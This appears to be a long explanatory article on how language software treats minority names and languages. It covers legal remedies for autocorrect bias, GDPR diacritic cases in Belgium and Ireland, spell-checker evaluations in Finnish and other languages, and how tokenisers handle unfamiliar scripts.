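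She then turns to the law of public accommodations, which covers businesses open to everyone, such as hotels and restaurants. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars them from discriminating on grounds of race, colour, religion or national origin. Dyal-Chand argues that phones and word processors are now as necessary to daily life as hotels and trains, so the companies that make them should have the same duty.

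The duty would also weaken the companies' secrecy. They protect the data behind autocorrect as a trade secret, so outsiders cannot examine it. Dyal-Chand compares the companies to a restaurant owner who says he doesn't know why a waiter refused to serve a Black customer, but that everyone should trust him to do better. She thinks courts should reject this excuse from a software company, as they would from a restaurant.

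Her other proposals depend less on the courts. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the American ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, could issue guidelines on bias in algorithms. Customers could boycott the worst products or shame their makers in public. Companies could make simple design changes, such as leaving capitalised words alone.

Dyal-Chand's legal argument is most vulnerable on the word "place". The Civil Rights Act covers a "place of public accommodation", and American courts disagree about whether something that exists only as software can be one. Most of the cases she cites concern the Americans with Disabilities Act, which uses similar wording. In 2012 a federal court in Massachusetts decided that the Act covered Netflix's streaming service, but in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a disability claim against eBay because the site had no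 connection to any "actual, physical place". Dyal-Chand regards the split as a technical quarrel over "place" and "space", and she may be right that the wording will come to look dated. But judges still have to apply the statute as worded, and Microsoft Word is further from a physical shop than most websites are.

Even a judge who accepted that Word is a place would have to decide whether an incomplete list of names discriminates by race or national origin. A customer called Ayaan can still buy the program. Dyal-Chand also accepts that autocorrect recognises the names of many people of colour and fails to recognise those of many white people. The British results support this, since Word marked *Teddie* and *Macsen* as well as *Izhaan*. She suggests that New Jersey law may be a better model, because it bars businesses open to the public from arbitrarily excluding anyone. Customers would then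 not need to prove racial discrimination, but the claim would still be difficult because a customer with an unlisted name already has the product and is complaining about how well it works.

The Federal Trade Commission looks like the more promising route, because a rule against unfair practices does not depend on a "place" or on sorting customers by race. The commission would still have to decide that a red line under a name is an injury serious enough to act on.

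Microsoft's update counts against Dyal-Chand's claim that "there is no self-regulatory fix for the red squiggly underlines". Four years after she wrote this, Microsoft removed most of the underlines from British first names without any new law. But it did so after a year of bad publicity, and public shaming was one of the remedies she recommended.

### When a stored name is wrong

Europeans have a firmer legal right over their names, but it applies to how organisations record them. Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them. Several people have used this right against organisations whose computers cannot store accents.

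In February 2018 a customer complained to a Belgian bank that his cheques, transfer forms and bank card showed his surname in capitals, without the accent on its final *é*. The bank replied that it could not help. Its customer system dated from 1995 and ran on an American mainframe that used EBCDIC, a character set IBM had derived from punched-card codes in the early 1960s. EBCDIC originally had no accented letters. IBM had since added them, but the bank had never updated its own application to use them. It promised that a new system would support accents.

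The Belgian data protection authority ordered the bank to correct the name in May 2019, and the bank appealed. The Brussels Court of Appeal (2019) rejected nearly all of the bank's defence. It held that the correct spelling of a surname is the one in the official population register. The customer's identity card carried the accent, which showed that a computer could print it. Months of programming work and extra cost did not entitle the bank to ignore his rights, and he did not need to show that the missing accent had harmed him.

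The bank had also argued that capital letters do not need accents. The court answered that linguistic rules were irrelevant, because a name is not a "word" of the kind they govern. Makers of spell-checkers have generally assumed that names are subject to these rules.

The court found that the bank had replied to the customer in time, and it criticised the authority for not giving enough reasons for its decision. On the main question, however, the judgment of 9 October 2019 obliges banks to spell their clients' names with the correct accents, according to CEE Legal Matters' *(Non)Use of Diacritics and Right to Correction of Incorrect Personal Data*.

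Ireland's Data Protection Commission reached a different result. It had enough of these complaints to publish a note on them, *Examination of Right to Rectification complaints* (2019), two weeks before the Belgian order. In *Case Studies Accuracy*, the Commission describes a patient's complaint that a hospital group stored his name without its fada. The group explained that its patient system would read the accent as a command. The system due to replace it would not accept fadas either, because other hospital systems could not handle them.

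The commission sided with the hospitals. Staff identified patients by number as well as by name, so they could identify the man without the accent. Changing the system would cost money and might cause errors when staff matched records, which could put him at risk. The commission concluded that the right to correction is "not an absolute right", but it asked the hospital group to add a note to the man's file recording that his name has a fada.

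The two authorities disagreed about how to read Article 16 of the same law. Its first sentence gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected, and its second gives them the right to have incomplete data completed, "taking into account the purposes of the processing". The Irish commission treated those purposes as a limit on the whole right, and since the purpose was to treat a patient, it considered a name without its accent good enough. The Brussels court relied on the first sentence, which has no such limit, and held that it does not allow a test of whether a request is reasonable. A separate article on accuracy mentions both purposes and reasonable steps, so the Irish reading has some support in the text.

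An Irish court has since made the commission reconsider. According to Casemine's *De Spainn v An Coimisiún Um Chosaint Sonraí*, Julian de Spainn complained that Aer Lingus and Bank of Ireland had recorded his name and address without fadas. The commission rejected his complaints because the companies said their computers couldn't process the accent. When he went to the High Court, the commission conceded that its decision was flawed. According to Decisis' *De Spainn v An Coimisiún um Chosaint Sonraí*, the court set the decision aside in 2024 and told the commission to properly consider the expert evidence on what the companies' systems could do. The court did not rule that he was entitled to his fadas.

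All of these cases concern names in an organisation's files. Girls called *Fiadh* have nothing to correct under Article 16 when Word underlines their name in red, because neither the red line nor Word's dictionary contains data about them. The right might help if autocorrect changed a name while a clerk was entering it and the wrong version stayed on file. The person could then ask the organisation to correct its record, but would have no claim under Article 16 against the keyboard's maker unless that company also held the record.

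## Are newer spell-checkers better for languages with many word forms?

Microsoft's latest English spell-checker marks far fewer names as errors than the version before it, but newer checkers may have made things worse for Finnish writers. Flammie Pirinen, a language technologist at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, noticed people in online forums blaming autocorrect for mistakes they found too hard to fix by hand. Pirinen suspected that checkers trained on large amounts of mostly English text do worse in Finnish than checkers that use a dictionary and grammar rules.

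### *Alice* in Finnish

Pirinen (2025), in *Can advances in NLP lead to worse results for Uralic languages*, tested this on an early twentieth-century Finnish translation of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which has 18,861 words. (The Uralic languages include Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and the Sámi languages.) The book should contain few errors, because its spelling is very close to the modern standard and publishers of the time proofread carefully.

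Google Docs, ChatGPT and omorfi checked the book in May 2025. Google does not publish how its checker works, but Pirinen assumes that it relies at least partly on statistics or language models. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, was given the book as a file and asked to list only words that are not valid Finnish in any context. Omorfi is a free checker that, like the Quechua one, uses a dictionary and a finite-state network of endings.

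A native speaker then judged whether each word the programs had marked was a valid Finnish word. The book contained 63 invalid words. In the table below, recall is the share of these 63 that a program marked.

| | Google Docs | ChatGPT | omorfi |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 565 | 75 | 59 |
| Errors marked | 41 | 4 | 43 |
| Missed errors | 22 | 59 | 20 |
| Precision | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.68 |

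Google marked about eight correct words as errors on each of the book's 70 pages, while omorfi marked less than one. Omorfi also caught two more real errors than Google did.

ChatGPT's false alarms and recall can't be compared with the others' because after about 70 items it began to give empty answers and then started again from the beginning. Its recall mostly reflects how early it broke off. Its precision is more informative, and it was low, as only four of the 79 words it listed were really errors. It also explained its choices, sometimes absurdly, as when it rejected *torkuksissa* as a likely typo for *torkuksissa*. Pirinen preferred its note that *herttuatar* ("duchess") was valid but archaic, because a writer who reads that can ignore the mark with some confidence. Pirinen suggests combining the two kinds of software, using rules to check whether a word is valid and a language model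 to explain the result.

### Which words they marked

Google wrongly marked 211 inflected words as errors, its largest group of false alarms, while omorfi marked four. The words Google marked include *myöhästynkin* ("I will be late too") and *vaikeroidessaan* ("while they were whining"), which each have at least two endings. According to Pirinen, such combinations are too rare, even in a very large collection of text, for a program to learn them from examples. A rule-based program only has to recognise the verb and each of its endings.

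Compounds made up the next largest group, with 169 false alarms from Google, 38 from ChatGPT and 18 from omorfi. Google marked *pääkallonkuva* ("picture of a skull") and *kyynellammikko* ("lake of tears") as errors, and ChatGPT marked *herttakuningatar*, the Queen of Hearts. Omorfi has rules for compounds but still marked *tuulennopeasti* ("as fast as the wind").

All these programs had less trouble with names than Microsoft Word had in Britain. Google marked 12 names as errors, including *Ellakaan*, which is *Ella* with an ending meaning "either". Omorfi marked eight, among them *Morcar* and *Stigand*, two figures from English history whom the Mouse mentions in the story. Most of the other words that omorfi wrongly marked were missing from its dictionary, such as *satakaunoja*, an old name for a flower. Some false alarms had no obvious cause, such as *vai*, a common word for "or".

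Google Docs offers only one correction for each word it marks, and some of these corrections were worse than the false alarm. It suggested replacing forms of *koettaa* ("to attempt") with forms of *koittaa* ("to dawn"), a confusion that Finnish teachers spend time correcting in beginners. It also suggested changing *ja pani* ("and put") to *japani* ("Japanese").

### What an ordinary writer would see

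A precision of 0.07 means that 93 per cent of the words Google marked as errors were correct, but precision tends to be low on a text with hardly any errors. Only one word in 300 of the Finnish *Alice* counted as an error, and most people who use a spell-checker make mistakes more often than that.

The same results give a fairer estimate for a writer who makes more errors. The calculation needs two rates that depend less than precision does on how many errors the text contains. One is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct words that a program marks. Google marked 565 of the 18,798 correct words, or 30 in every 1,000, and omorfi marked 59, or 3 in every 1,000. The other is recall. If *e* is the share of words that the writer misspells, *f* the false-alarm rate and *r* the recall, then

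share of marks that are wrong = (1 − *e*)*f* ÷ [(1 − *e*)*f* + *er*]

Suppose someone writes 10,000 words and misspells 2 per cent of them, which leaves 9,800 correct words and 200 errors.

| | Google Docs | omorfi |
|---|---|---|
| Correct words marked | 295 | 31 |
| Misspelled words marked | 130 | 137 |
| Share of marks that are wrong | 69% | 18% |

For this writer, most of omorfi's marks would be right and most of Google's would be wrong. A writer would have to misspell about one word in 23 for half of Google's marks to be right, compared with about one in 220 for omorfi's.

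The estimate assumes that both programs catch ordinary slips as often as they caught the errors in *Alice*, which is doubtful because only two of those 63 errors were plain typing mistakes. The others include dialect forms such as *sittennii* for *sitenkin*, French words, words that the translator stretched for emphasis, and compounds that older spelling rules may have allowed. Both programs would probably do better on typing mistakes. But even if they caught every one, 60 per cent of Google's marks would still be wrong, compared with 13 per cent of omorfi's.

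It is also debatable whether those odd words are errors. Pirinen includes them because people expect a checker to mark them, but accepts that many need no correction in this book. The translator used the dialect words deliberately, so a reader could reasonably call marking them a false alarm. If only the two typos counted as errors, Google's false-alarm rate would rise to 32 in 1,000 and omorfi's to just over 5. Google's rate would then be about six times omorfi's instead of about ten, which is still a large gap.

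### What one book can't settle

The experiment covers one book in one language. The book is an old children's fantasy full of unusual words, and a checker that learned from modern text might do much better on a newspaper article or an email. Pirinen is also omorfi's main developer. This is less of a concern because anyone who knows Finnish can check whether *kyynellammikko* is a word, but somebody else should still repeat the test. The paper's counts are also slightly inconsistent, since its breakdown by type of word gives Google 611 false alarms instead of 565.

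The test can't be repeated exactly, because Google Docs showed no version number and both Google and OpenAI can change their products at any time. Google Docs did far worse than omorfi, but nobody outside Google can be sure that statistical methods are the reason.

Pirinen also concludes that Finnish spell-checking has become significantly worse over the decades, and writes that so many false alarms would have been unacceptable in an office program in the 1990s. That may be true, but the experiment did not include a program from the 1990s. Omorfi uses an older approach but is a current program.

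Finnish is also better supported than the minority languages it stands in for here, with about five million speakers, a national body that sets its standard, and schools that teach in it. Pirinen chose it partly because a test needs texts and an established checker, which smaller languages often lack. A program that learns from text should do even worse in a language with less text, though this experiment doesn't show that.

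In *Exploring Limitations and Risks of LLM-Based Grammatical Error Correction for Indigenous Languages*, Pirinen and Wiechetek (2025) had already tested language models on North Sámi, an Indigenous language of northern Europe that is related to Finnish but has far fewer speakers. In the slides from their talk, published by Divvun (2025), the university's group for Sámi language tools, they conclude that the failures are critical and "the output cannot be trusted".

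### Language models trained to correct spelling

Other researchers have found that language models easily beat the older tools. In *LMSpell*, Gunathilake, Karunarathna and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight language models, which means they trained existing models further on examples of one task. Each model was trained on about 5,000 sentences with spelling errors, paired with corrected versions. They did this in nine languages and compared the results with four established tools: Hunspell, Aspell, SymSpell and JamSpell. JamSpell also learns from text, but in a much simpler way than a language model.

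The corrections were scored with F0.5, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 100 and gives more weight to precision. The table compares the best model with the best older tool in six of the languages.

| Language | Best fine-tuned model | Best older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 96 | 39 (Hunspell) |
| French | 87 | 47 (JamSpell) |
| Turkish | 75 | 44 (SymSpell) |
| Sinhala | 62 | 37 (JamSpell) |
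| Azerbaijani | 60 | 24 (Aspell) |
| Bulgarian | 50 | 42 (JamSpell) |

None of the nine languages is Uralic. Turkish is the closest to Finnish in structure, because it also builds long words by stacking endings. The best model did very well in Turkish, but five of the eight scored below SymSpell, a fast lookup tool, and one of those five, mT5, scored 1. Newer tools were not always better, and the models that beat SymSpell in Turkish were mostly the largest ones.

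The study has encouraging results for languages with little data. The researchers took 5,000 correct Sinhala sentences and used a program to add errors by inserting, deleting and replacing letters. A model called Gemma 2 learned more from these artificial errors than from the original training sentences, and its score rose from 62 to 69. A community could therefore train a checker without first collecting thousands of its members' mistakes. It would still need a model that can learn the language and a realistic test. The researchers found no suitable datasets for languages in their two least-resourced categories.

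### Why the two results can both be true

Fine-tuning makes a large difference. Gemma 2 scored 4 on the Sinhala test before fine-tuning and 83 after training on the full set of about 510,000 sentences. Llama 3.1 went from 39 to 76. An older tool scored 37, far above Gemma's score before fine-tuning and close to Llama's. Pirinen used ChatGPT through its ordinary chat window, with no special training in Finnish spelling. Google's checker is presumably designed for the task, but nobody outside the company knows how much Finnish text was used to build it.

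The older tools in the two studies also differ. Omorfi can split a Finnish word with several endings into its parts. Gunathilake and colleagues left Aspell out of the Korean test partly because its system of endings could not handle Korean, and none of their four tools uses a finite-state network as omorfi does. They show that a tuned model beats Hunspell or Aspell, but it is not yet known whether it would beat omorfi in Finnish.

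The choice of test text also affects which program does better. In the Sinhala test about 7 per cent of all characters were wrong, so a program that changed too much could still fix many real errors, but *Alice* contained almost none. Many of the test errors were also artificial. For Bulgarian, a script had inserted seven kinds of error into sentences from Wikipedia. The models trained on sentences from the same collection as the test sentences, so they could learn the script's error patterns, whereas Hunspell and Aspell could not.

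Scores fell sharply on less familiar text. The Gemma model that scored 83 on its own Sinhala test scored 58 on newspapers, 36 on Wikipedia and 32 on social media, where people write informally and mix languages. The researchers did not run the older tools on these texts, so the model may still be ahead of them there. But its score of 83 is a poor guide to how it would treat an ordinary message.

Unlike most of these tests, *TiSpell* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a study of Tibetan, measured how much a program changes correct text. The study trained a neural model on 50,000 sentences and compared it with Hunspell on correct and corrupted text. On correct text, where 100 means that the program changed nothing, Hunspell scored 99.6 and the new model 99.2. On text with wrong letters, where leaving every error in place would have scored 90.6, Hunspell scored 92.6 and the model 98.3. The model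 did slightly more damage to correct text but repaired about four times as much of the faulty text.

That is far below Google's ten false alarms for every one of omorfi's, and it suggests that a program that learns from text doesn't have to flag so many correct words. The result may not hold for Finnish, where words have far more forms.

### Tests in 2026

The closest recent evidence comes from Estonian, a near relative of Finnish. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Errors*, gave two small open models from 2024 about eight examples of corrected sentences, then asked them to correct the grammar and spelling of new ones. On one English test, between 54 and 60 per cent of the models' changes were right, depending on how the researchers chose the examples. On Estonian, between 7 and 16 per cent were right. Models without special training tend to rewrite correct passages to make them smoother,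 and here each needless change counts as a false alarm. The best of these Estonian results has an F0.5 of 17, while a translation model that other researchers had fine-tuned for correction scores 63. This is the same pattern as in Sinhala.

Larger and more recent models do much better, at least when they only have to judge a sentence. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested whether 53 models could tell if sentences in 30 languages, including Finnish, contained grammar or spelling mistakes. Linguists wrote the sentences to fool language models, and half of the sentences were correct. One Finnish sentence, which used *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" instead of the standard *Thaimaahan*, fooled three of the five models the linguists tried their sentences on.

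The best models in this test scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then gave five model set-ups 541 more ordinary sentences, and the scores rose to between 0.68 and 0.94. The top score corresponds to about 97 right answers in 100. It slightly overstates how well the model does, because the researchers had removed the hardest sentences, keeping only those that at most one of the five trial models got wrong.

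In the hard test, the models more often accepted a faulty sentence than rejected a correct one. The Estonian models did the reverse and changed far too much. Part of the difference probably comes from the models, since the Estonian test used two small ones from 2024. The task also matters, because a model that has to produce a corrected text can change any word, while one that answers yes or no can simply accept the sentence.

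Burkert and colleagues also chose languages with one settled standard, and left out Kurdish because it has two. Their results therefore provide little evidence about languages in which people disagree about the correct spelling. The models judged whole sentences, so their scores cannot be converted into false alarms per 1,000 words. Nobody appears to have repeated Pirinen's count with a model from 2026, in Finnish or in any smaller language.

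*Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) uses language models to correct speech-recognition transcripts in West Frisian, a minority language of the Netherlands. OpenAI's GPT models improved the transcripts substantially, even for recordings that had never been public, so the models were probably not just reproducing memorised text. The open model Qwen3 rarely changed anything.

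*OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) tested language models on a task similar to spell-checking, correcting scanned historical texts. Six of seven models improved the English texts, but none of the open models, which did not officially support Finnish, improved the Finnish ones.

How a model behaves also depends on its instructions. *How Far Can Prompting Go for Minimal-Edit Ukrainian Grammatical Error Correction?* (2026) tested current models on Ukrainian, another language with many endings, and asked them to change only what was wrong. Better instructions raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, from 61 to 68, but raised GPT-5.4's by only about one point. People who use a checker in a word processor or phone never see these instructions and usually cannot change them, so the company that writes them partly decides how often the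 software interferes with correct words.

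## What does a tokeniser do to unfamiliar words and scripts?

The language models that now correct text receive it from a tokeniser. Most current tokenisers accept any word, and they split one that is missing from their vocabulary into several pieces, sometimes smaller than a letter. Some older tokenisers lose the word altogether, and some programs remove part of it before splitting it.

### How a vocabulary grows

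Most developers build a vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, a method that *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) traces to Gage's work in 1994. The program starts with single characters as tokens. It searches a large collection of text for the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often and joins that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose.

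Suppose the text contains only four different words: *the* 50 times, *then* 20 times, *hen* 10 times and the Wolof word *dëkk* ("village") 4 times.

| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *h* + *e* | 80 | *he* |
| 2 | *t* + *he* | 70 | *the* |
| 3 | *the* + *n* | 20 | *then* |
| 4 | *he* + *n* | 10 | *hen* |
| 5 | *d* + *ë* | 4 | *dë* |

After four steps every English word is a single token, but *dëkk* is still four separate letters. Steps 5 to 7 would merge those letters into one token too, unless the developers stop at step 4.

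The tokeniser splits new text by making the same joins in the same order. Suppose the vocabulary also contains every single letter, and someone types the Kenyan surname *Kathenge* in lower case. The tokeniser joins *h* and *e*, adds *t* and then *n*, and ends up with *k*, *a*, *then*, *g* and *e*. The longest piece is an English word unrelated to the name. A language model can still learn that this sequence is a surname if the name is common enough in its training text.

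Real vocabularies often hold more than 100,000 tokens, but languages compete for them in the same way. *MoTo* (2026), which proposes a separate tokeniser for each language, points out that a language that dominates the training text will dominate a vocabulary of any size. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the mix of languages. In the full collection of text, English made up 29.2 per cent and a group of 95 mostly smaller languages made up 26.8 per cent. When the researchers limited every language to the same modest amount of text, English fell to 1.0 per cent and the group rose to 94.1 per cent. Many of those 95 languages then needed fewer tokens for the same text.

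English can take the largest share of a vocabulary meant for other languages. *BHARATI* (2026) describes a tokeniser for classical Indian languages in which English has about 10,000 of the 32,000 entries, partly because every part of the training material included some English. Sanskrit has 3,500 entries from 56 megabytes of text, and Tamil has 3,000 from 135 megabytes. The paper attributes Sanskrit's larger share, despite its smaller amount of text, to its many word forms and to a deliberate effort to include classical vocabulary.

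### One Odia word, two fallbacks

A tokeniser can handle an unfamiliar word in familiar letters by joining pairs, but it needs another way to handle a character missing from its vocabulary.

The Odia word ପୁସ୍ତକ (*pustaka*) means "book". Odia is the main language of Odisha, a state in eastern India. The word has six characters in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number: four consonants, a vowel sign and a mark that joins two of the consonants. Computers usually store each Odia character as three bytes, so the whole word takes 18.

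With byte fallback, a tokeniser that has no Odia characters produces one token for each byte, or 18 for the whole word. The first byte is the same for every Odia character and the second has only two possible values, so most of the information is in the third. A program can still turn the 18 tokens back into exactly the same word.

Other tokenisers replace the whole word with a single unknown-token marker. They do the same to every Odia word they cannot build, so a sentence of ten such words becomes ten identical markers. A language model then receives the same input for the Odia words for "book" and "potato", and neither a larger model nor longer training can recover the difference.

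Researchers often compare tokenisers by their fertility, the average number of tokens they produce per word. A low figure normally means that the vocabulary suits the language. By that measure, byte fallback looks very poor on *pustaka*, at 18 tokens, and the unknown-token marker looks ideal, at one.

### Pramod's measurements

In an October 2026 study, *Efficiency Measured in English*, Pramod ran the tokenisers of three models on 400 sentences in each of eleven scripts: nine Indian scripts, the Latin alphabet and the Perso-Arabic script. TinyLlama, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and byte fallback. Multilingual BERT, a Google model from 2018, has about 120,000 tokens and an unknown-token marker. MuRIL, which was built for Indian languages, has 197,000 tokens.

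The table gives tokens per word for seven of the scripts. The last column shows how many words fit into TinyLlama's context window, the 2,048 tokens it can take in at once.

| Script | TinyLlama | Multilingual BERT | MuRIL | Words in TinyLlama's window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1,528 |
| Devanagari (Hindi and others) | 6.67 | 2.70 | 1.40 | 307 |
| Bengali | 9.59 | 3.74 | 1.45 | 214 |
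| Malayalam | 11.79 | 5.22 | 2.26 | 174 |
| Odia | 18.02 | 1.10 | 1.59 | 114 |
| Telugu | 21.04 | 3.85 | 2.02 | 97 |
| Kannada | 22.60 | 4.32 | 1.75 | 91 |

Pramod predicted TinyLlama's Odia result before measuring it. If a vocabulary contains no Odia, the number of tokens per word should equal the average number of bytes per word, which was 18.1 in these sentences. TinyLlama produced 18.02 tokens per word, and 93.6 per cent of its tokens were raw bytes. Telugu, Gujarati, Kannada and Gurmukhi (the script of Punjabi in India) reached between 85 and 95 per cent of their own maximum of one token per byte.

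The best fertility in the study is multilingual BERT's 1.10 on Odia, which is better than its score on Latin text. But 87.9 per cent of its Odia tokens are unknown-token markers, so ranking the tokenisers by fertility alone would favour one that lost most of the text.

Researchers usually check for this kind of failure by counting unknown-token markers. This works for multilingual BERT but not for TinyLlama, because a tokeniser with byte fallback never produces the marker. TinyLlama's unknown-token rate was 0.0 per cent for every script, including the one it reduced to bytes. Pramod therefore asks researchers to publish the share of fallback tokens next to any fertility figure.

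The gap between 1,528 English words and 91 Kannada words overstates the difference in content. Kannada uses endings for much of what English expresses with separate words, so its words are long, about 25 bytes each in this text, and 91 of them convey more than 91 English words.

Pramod concludes that vocabulary limits these models, rather than their number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training). MuRIL has about a fifth of TinyLlama's parameters, yet it needs only 1.23 to 2.26 tokens per word in every script and uses neither fallback. The conclusion is certainly right about token counts, which depend only on the tokeniser. It doesn't show that MuRIL would give better answers, and MuRIL is a type of model that analyses text rather than writing it.

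The study has other limits, most of which Pramod states. All three models are small and several years old, and newer ones can take in far more than 2,048 tokens. A machine translated the sentences, which matters little for counting tokens, but they don't show how people write on their phones. The study counts tokens by script, so Hindi, Marathi and Nepali share one figure. Pramod has not yet measured whether the extra tokens make a model less accurate.

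### Current vocabularies

Newer tokenisers do much better on some of these scripts. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, ran the tokenisers of three current open models on 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages. All three vocabularies include a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, so they can represent any text. The table gives the share of all tokens that were pieces of a character missing from the vocabulary.

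| Language | Qwen3.8 (248,000 tokens) | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash (200,000) | MiniCPM5-2B (131,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003% | 0.004% | 0.03% |
| Vietnamese | 0.1% | 4.4% | 13.4% |
| Hebrew | 0.2% | 12.3% | 43.9% |
| Kannada | 2.0% | 46.0% | 38.6% |
| Khmer | 12.2% | 50.3% | 96.0% |
| Lao | 16.5% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Amharic | 45.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

Qwen3.8's tokeniser no longer has trouble with Kannada, but it still does with Amharic, which tens of millions of Ethiopians speak. Its average Amharic token is 1.9 bytes long, which is less than one letter, while its average token in English web text is more than four letters long.

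A larger vocabulary helps only if its developers build it from the right text. MiniMax's vocabulary is slightly larger than MuRIL's, but nearly half of the tokens it produced for Kannada were stray bytes, while MuRIL produced none. MiniCPM5 has the smallest vocabulary of the three but handles Thai far better than MiniMax.

Missing characters also affect the largest languages. More than four-fifths of Qwen3.8's byte fallback in Chinese comes from rare characters with no token of their own, such as 祯, which appears in given names. As with spell-checkers, unusual names can cause problems for people writing a dominant language.

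*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) examined tokenisers from OpenAI, Mistral, Alibaba and Microsoft and counted 25 scripts in Unicode that all four break into bytes because they lack a suitable vocabulary. Nine are in use today, including Adlam, which two teenagers in Guinea invented in the 1980s to write Fulani. Fukui is a psychiatrist, not a specialist in tokenisers, and for most scripts he tested lists of letters because he had no parallel texts, so his count is a useful but rough guide to how many scripts are affected.

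Fukui goes too far in comparing byte fallback to treating each letter as "meaningless noise". Zhang and colleagues estimate that fallback bytes make up about two in every thousand tokens of a typical training mixture, so a model of Qwen's scale would be trained on hundreds of millions of examples of a typical byte. They also examined the values that four models had learned for each byte token, and only the 13 bytes that can never occur in valid text were still at their starting values. In earlier work, they removed all of one Qwen model's ordinary tokens, leaving only bytes, and its Chinese recovered after a few hundred million bytes of further training.

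A model can therefore learn to use bytes, but it needs text in the script to learn from. Most of the bytes it is trained on belong to rare Chinese characters, emoji and other scripts, and it learns very little about Adlam from them.

### Accents that disappear before the cutting

Text can also lose information before a tokeniser splits it. Many programs clean up the text first, often by removing accents and other marks, as the lower-casing versions of BERT did. In Yoruba, *ọkọ* means husband, *ọkọ̀* vehicle, *ọkọ́* hoe and *oko* farm, but without the marks all four are written *oko*. Neither fertility nor a count of unknown-token markers reveals the loss, because the tokeniser receives an ordinary word.

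*Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024) argues for keeping diacritics and notes that Hugging Face's widely used library of tokeniser tools includes a step that strips them. Developers have reasons to use this step for Arabic and Hebrew. Writers of these languages usually leave out most vowel marks, and when the marks are present, three common tokenisers need two to four times as many tokens, often cutting between a letter and its mark. Stripping the marks makes such text look like most other Arabic or Hebrew, but in Yoruba it makes different words identical. Tokenisers for current chat models generally keep accents.

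### Do missing characters lead to worse results?

Multilingual BERT loses some unfamiliar text outright. In *UNKs Everywhere*, Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020) built a new vocabulary for each of 17 languages and measured how much of it could not be built from the model's own tokens. The share was 86 per cent for Amharic, 79 per cent for Khmer, 75 per cent for Sinhala and 1 per cent for Wolof, which uses Latin letters.

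The researchers then trained the model to find the names of people, places and organisations in a widely used language such as English, and tested it on the other languages. Languages with more unspellable vocabulary tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The five languages whose scripts were new to the model averaged 6.6 out of 100.

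The correlation could just mean that the model had never been trained on those languages, so the researchers gave it extra training on Wikipedia text in each one. The average for the five languages rose to 18.9 with the old vocabulary and to 52.5 with a new vocabulary for each language. The training text was the same in both cases, so most of the improvement must come from the vocabulary.

The new vocabularies made almost no difference in nine other languages, which were also new to the model but used scripts it had characters for. The average score was 52.2 before and 51.0 after. Cutting a Wolof word into odd pieces seems to do much less harm than erasing an Amharic one. The researchers caution that testing the model on finding names may overstate its ability, because many names in these texts are in Latin letters. On a test of Amharic grammar, the same new vocabulary raised the strictest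 score only from 7.7 to 9.9.

In *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of missing characters from the effect of meaning. They trained 16 models from scratch on text in its usual script, the same text in Latin letters, or a scrambled Latin version. The scrambling shifted every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, which can turn *apple* into *ettpi*. On languages new to the models, the scrambled text beat the original script in eleven of twelve comparisons. It produced fewer unknown-token markers, which alone improved results. Unscrambled Latin text usually did better, apparently because languages then share longer pieces of words. Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, explained only a small part of the differences in score.

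With byte fallback, the results depend on the task. In *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025) compared the number of tokens a language needs, relative to English, with the scores of three models. When the task was to copy the answer to a question from a passage, more tokens went with lower scores in all three models. When the task was to identify a dialect, more tokens went with higher scores in two of them. The researchers suggest that a small piece of a word, such as an accent with its own token, can reveal the dialect even if the model can't interpret the word.

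Their question-answering result rests on less evidence than its 24 varieties suggest. Eleven are kinds of English, seven are kinds of Arabic, and the other six are kinds of Swahili, Korean and Bengali. Multilingual BERT scored about 0.1 on both kinds of Korean and at least 0.6 on every other variety, so those two data points may account for much of the very strong correlation.

Large models can partly overcome a vocabulary with few tokens for a language, if the tokeniser preserves the text. *SEA-BED* (Ponwitayarat, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2025) tested embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that programs can compare meanings, in ten Southeast Asian languages. The small and large versions of Qwen3-Embedding share a vocabulary in which only about 0.02 per cent of the tokens are Lao. On Lao tests the small version scored 29.8 and the large one, with over thirteen times as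 many parameters, scored 78.2. So the number of parameters affects results, even though it has no effect on Pramod's token counts.

A model slightly smaller than the small Qwen got the highest Lao score, 83.9. Lao tokens make up nearly thirty times as large a share of its vocabulary as of Qwen's. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the score can't be credited to the vocabulary alone. Across all the languages, Ponwitayarat and colleagues found that a language's share of the vocabulary was a poor predictor of its scores, and they recommend adding training text before adding tokens.

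## What do longer token sequences cost, and can tokenisers be made fairer?

Companies that sell access to language models mostly charge by the token, so a text costs more in a language that the tokeniser splits into more pieces. The token premium is the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number needed for the same content in English.

### Measuring the premium

Researchers run the same text in two languages through a tokeniser and compare the token counts. Most use FLORES-200, a collection of about 3,000 English sentences with professional translations into some 200 languages. Some divide one language's total by the other's, while others average the ratios for each sentence, but it makes little difference. For Hindi on GPT-4o's tokeniser, the two methods give 1.57 and 1.59.

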